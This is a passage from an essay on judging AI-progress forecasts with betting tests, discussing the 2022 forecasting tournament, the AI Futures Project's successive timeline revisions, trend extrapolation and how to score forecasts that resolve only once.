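Both final figures are far above 20, the usual threshold for rejecting the forecasts at the 5% level. But neither is valid evidence, because nobody placed these bets in 2022 and the questions overlapped.

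Choosing bets after the outcomes are known can make correct forecasts look very poor. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 38 independent events a 10% chance. At least four of them will happen more than half the time. A critic who picks four that happened, and calculates the result of staking half the capital on each in turn at the forecast odds, will find that the capital grows by a factor of 5.5⁴, or about 915.

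The tickets were also defined in hindsight. Participants gave a range of possible scores or dates, and the percentages in the table are presumably the probabilities they assigned to a result at least as impressive as the actual one. Nobody could have named such a ticket in 2022, because it depends on the result. A bet defined this way has an infinite expected payoff even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the actual result occasionally lands far out in the tail, where the ticket's price is almost zero.

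Bets may be multiplied only if each outcome is known before the next forecast, and these bets overlap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants made all their forecasts between June and October 2022, before any of the four outcomes. The same general progress in language models then probably drove all four. For bets that overlap completely, Skeptic can split the money equally between them and take the average, which gives 9.6 against the superforecasters and 3.3 against the experts, both below 20.

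A better test would have used the betting curves of Arnold and colleagues, which Skeptic draws before seeing the result. A Skeptic who suspected in 2022 that the forecasts were too cautious could have drawn the line f(z) = 2z for each question, where z is the probability the forecast gave to less impressive results. The superforecasters' z values are 0.907, 0.928, 0.799 and 0.977, so the four bets would have multiplied their stakes by 1.8 on average. The average against the experts is 1.5. A bolder curve would have earned more, but Skeptic would have had to choose it in 2022, along with which of the 172 questions to bet on.

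It is now too late to arrange a fair bet against the tournament's remaining forecasts. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. A Skeptic who bought tickets at those prices today would know of roughly four years of progress that the forecasters could not have foreseen. The bet would test whether 1% is the right probability today, but the superforecasters claimed only that it was right when they made the forecast.

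The four outcomes show that these forecasters were too cautious about AI between 2022 and 2025, but not how much such forecasters generally err or whether they will err in the same direction next time.

### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow them, but most of the events it forecasts have not happened. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

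By early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August they were November 2027 and January 2030. In November Lifland and colleagues judged that a more demanding milestone, AI that can replace a company's human researchers, would likely be reached in 2027. Before that, Kokotajlo, then the most confident of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

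The forecasters made these changes partly because of new measurements and partly on judgement. In April, both shortened their estimates of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought necessary for replacing programmers from three years to one year, because the model Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The November revision followed an estimate by METR that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a probability below 4%. A Skeptic who had staked everything on it at those odds would now have more than 25 times as much capital. But nobody placed that bet, and it could only be settled by an estimate.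 METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speedup were anywhere between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2.

Forecast revisions can be tested, even though a revision does not show which forecast was right. If a forecaster's probability for a fixed event is right given everything known at the time, the expected change at the next revision is zero. Someone who can predict that 20% will become 30% next quarter can buy tickets at 20% and sell them at 30%. These bets settle every quarter, long before the event is resolved, and Ville's inequality applies to them too.

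The published medians can't be used directly for this test, because the test requires a probability for the same event each time. The event's definition must also stay the same, but the AI Futures Project only settled in August that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster can also pass the test by never changing the probability, at least until the event resolves.

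Expert surveys are similarly unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys taken a year apart. They conclude that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure calibration.

### Extrapolating the trend

In the Forecasting Research Institute's review, individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. Their median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm. The institute points out that the algorithms had an advantage, since many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

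Trend extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the recent past will continue to operate, an assumption that game-theoretic methods are designed to avoid. This assumption lets it make a sharp prediction from a handful of data points, whereas K29's guarantee is still vacuous after 38. For a regulator with forty quarters of data, trend extrapolation is a good choice as long as the assumption holds.

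The revenue question shows how the assumption can fail. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from a more accurate figure of $6.4 billion for the end of 2024 would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, to $30.4 billion. The extrapolated figure also depends on which trend one continues. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If Anthropic had grown tenfold from $0.9 billion and OpenAI had tripled from $5.5 billion, their combined revenue would have been $25.5 billion, much closer to the actual total.

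Small errors in a growth rate also compound. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo thought the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. In April he changed his estimate to four months. Over two years, the length would grow about 21-fold at the first rate and 64-fold at the second.

In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends to estimate when AI could replace human researchers. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated pointed to late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work pointed to mid-2028. These extrapolations don't account for AI speeding up AI research further, which would make the dates earlier, or for a deliberate slowdown, which would make them later.

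A developer that reacts to forecasts can break a trend just when the regulator relies on it most. If several quarters of growth lead to a forecast above 50% and the regulator intervenes, the next quarter no longer resembles the earlier ones. A betting test offers some protection, because Skeptic's capital can rise sharply after a break even if the earlier forecasts were good. It therefore makes sense to forecast from the trend and run a betting test, with stakes fixed beforehand, to detect when the trend stops working. Any expert who claims to forecast better than the trend can bet against it in the same way.

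### Forecasts that resolve only once

A guarantee about frequencies doesn't constrain any single forecast. One forecast among T can change the calibration error by at most about 1/T, so a method can be perfectly calibrated in the long run and assign any probability to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Betting can produce some evidence from one outcome, but not much. A bettor who stakes everything on an event with a forecast of p ends with 1/p times the stake if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A single bet can therefore multiply the stake by 20 or more only if the event happens after a forecast of 5% or less, or fails to happen after a forecast of 95% or more.

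Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If it arrives, a bettor who bet on it at 35% will have multiplied the stake by 2.9, and one who bet at 65% by 1.5. If it does not arrive, a bettor who bet against it will have multiplied the stake by 1.5 if the forecast was 35%, and by 2.9 if it was 65%. All of these returns are far below the factor of 20 needed to reject the forecast at the 5% level. If companies slow down deliberately, it may not be possible to score the forecast at all.

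Skill at short-range questions also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters held many different views about whether AI might destroy humanity. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about how much the scores matter.

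A long-range forecaster can name milestones that resolve early. *AI 2027* contained many of these, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with what happened. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace of quantitative progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and later changed this to about 75%.

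They used the pace to adjust the long-range forecast. The scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those periods become 32 and 51 months, so the transition would run from about December 2027 to July 2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028.

This calculation assumes that later stages will be delayed in the same proportion as earlier ones. That assumption is fragile, because in the November estimate the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, although the scenario's other measures had been running late. The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raised Lifland and Kokotajlo's February figure from 65% to 75%. They considered this a worse indicator, but a less careful forecaster could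 choose whichever average made the original prediction look more accurate.

Milestones are most informative when their probabilities differ widely between rival views. Suppose a milestone has a 60% probability on one view of AI progress and 50% on another. Reaching it would raise the odds in favour of the first view by a factor of only 1.2. Ten such results, with each forecast made after the previous one resolved, would raise them only about sixfold. If the probabilities were 80% and 20%, three results would raise the odds 64-fold. Sarma and colleagues suggest indicators that might divide opinion this way, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. The people who disagree would have to state their probabilities in advance.

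Asking more questions adds less information than their number suggests, because the outcomes depend on the same few companies and models. If a hundred outcomes in a quarter have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, their average is about as uncertain as the average of three independent ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, so a regulator could cheaply obtain thousands of forecasts every quarter, but the outcomes would still be correlated. How well these AI forecasters handle conditional questions is still unknown.

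Waiting longer would help more, because each new generation of models gives a partly new result. But the next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human researchers about three years before then.
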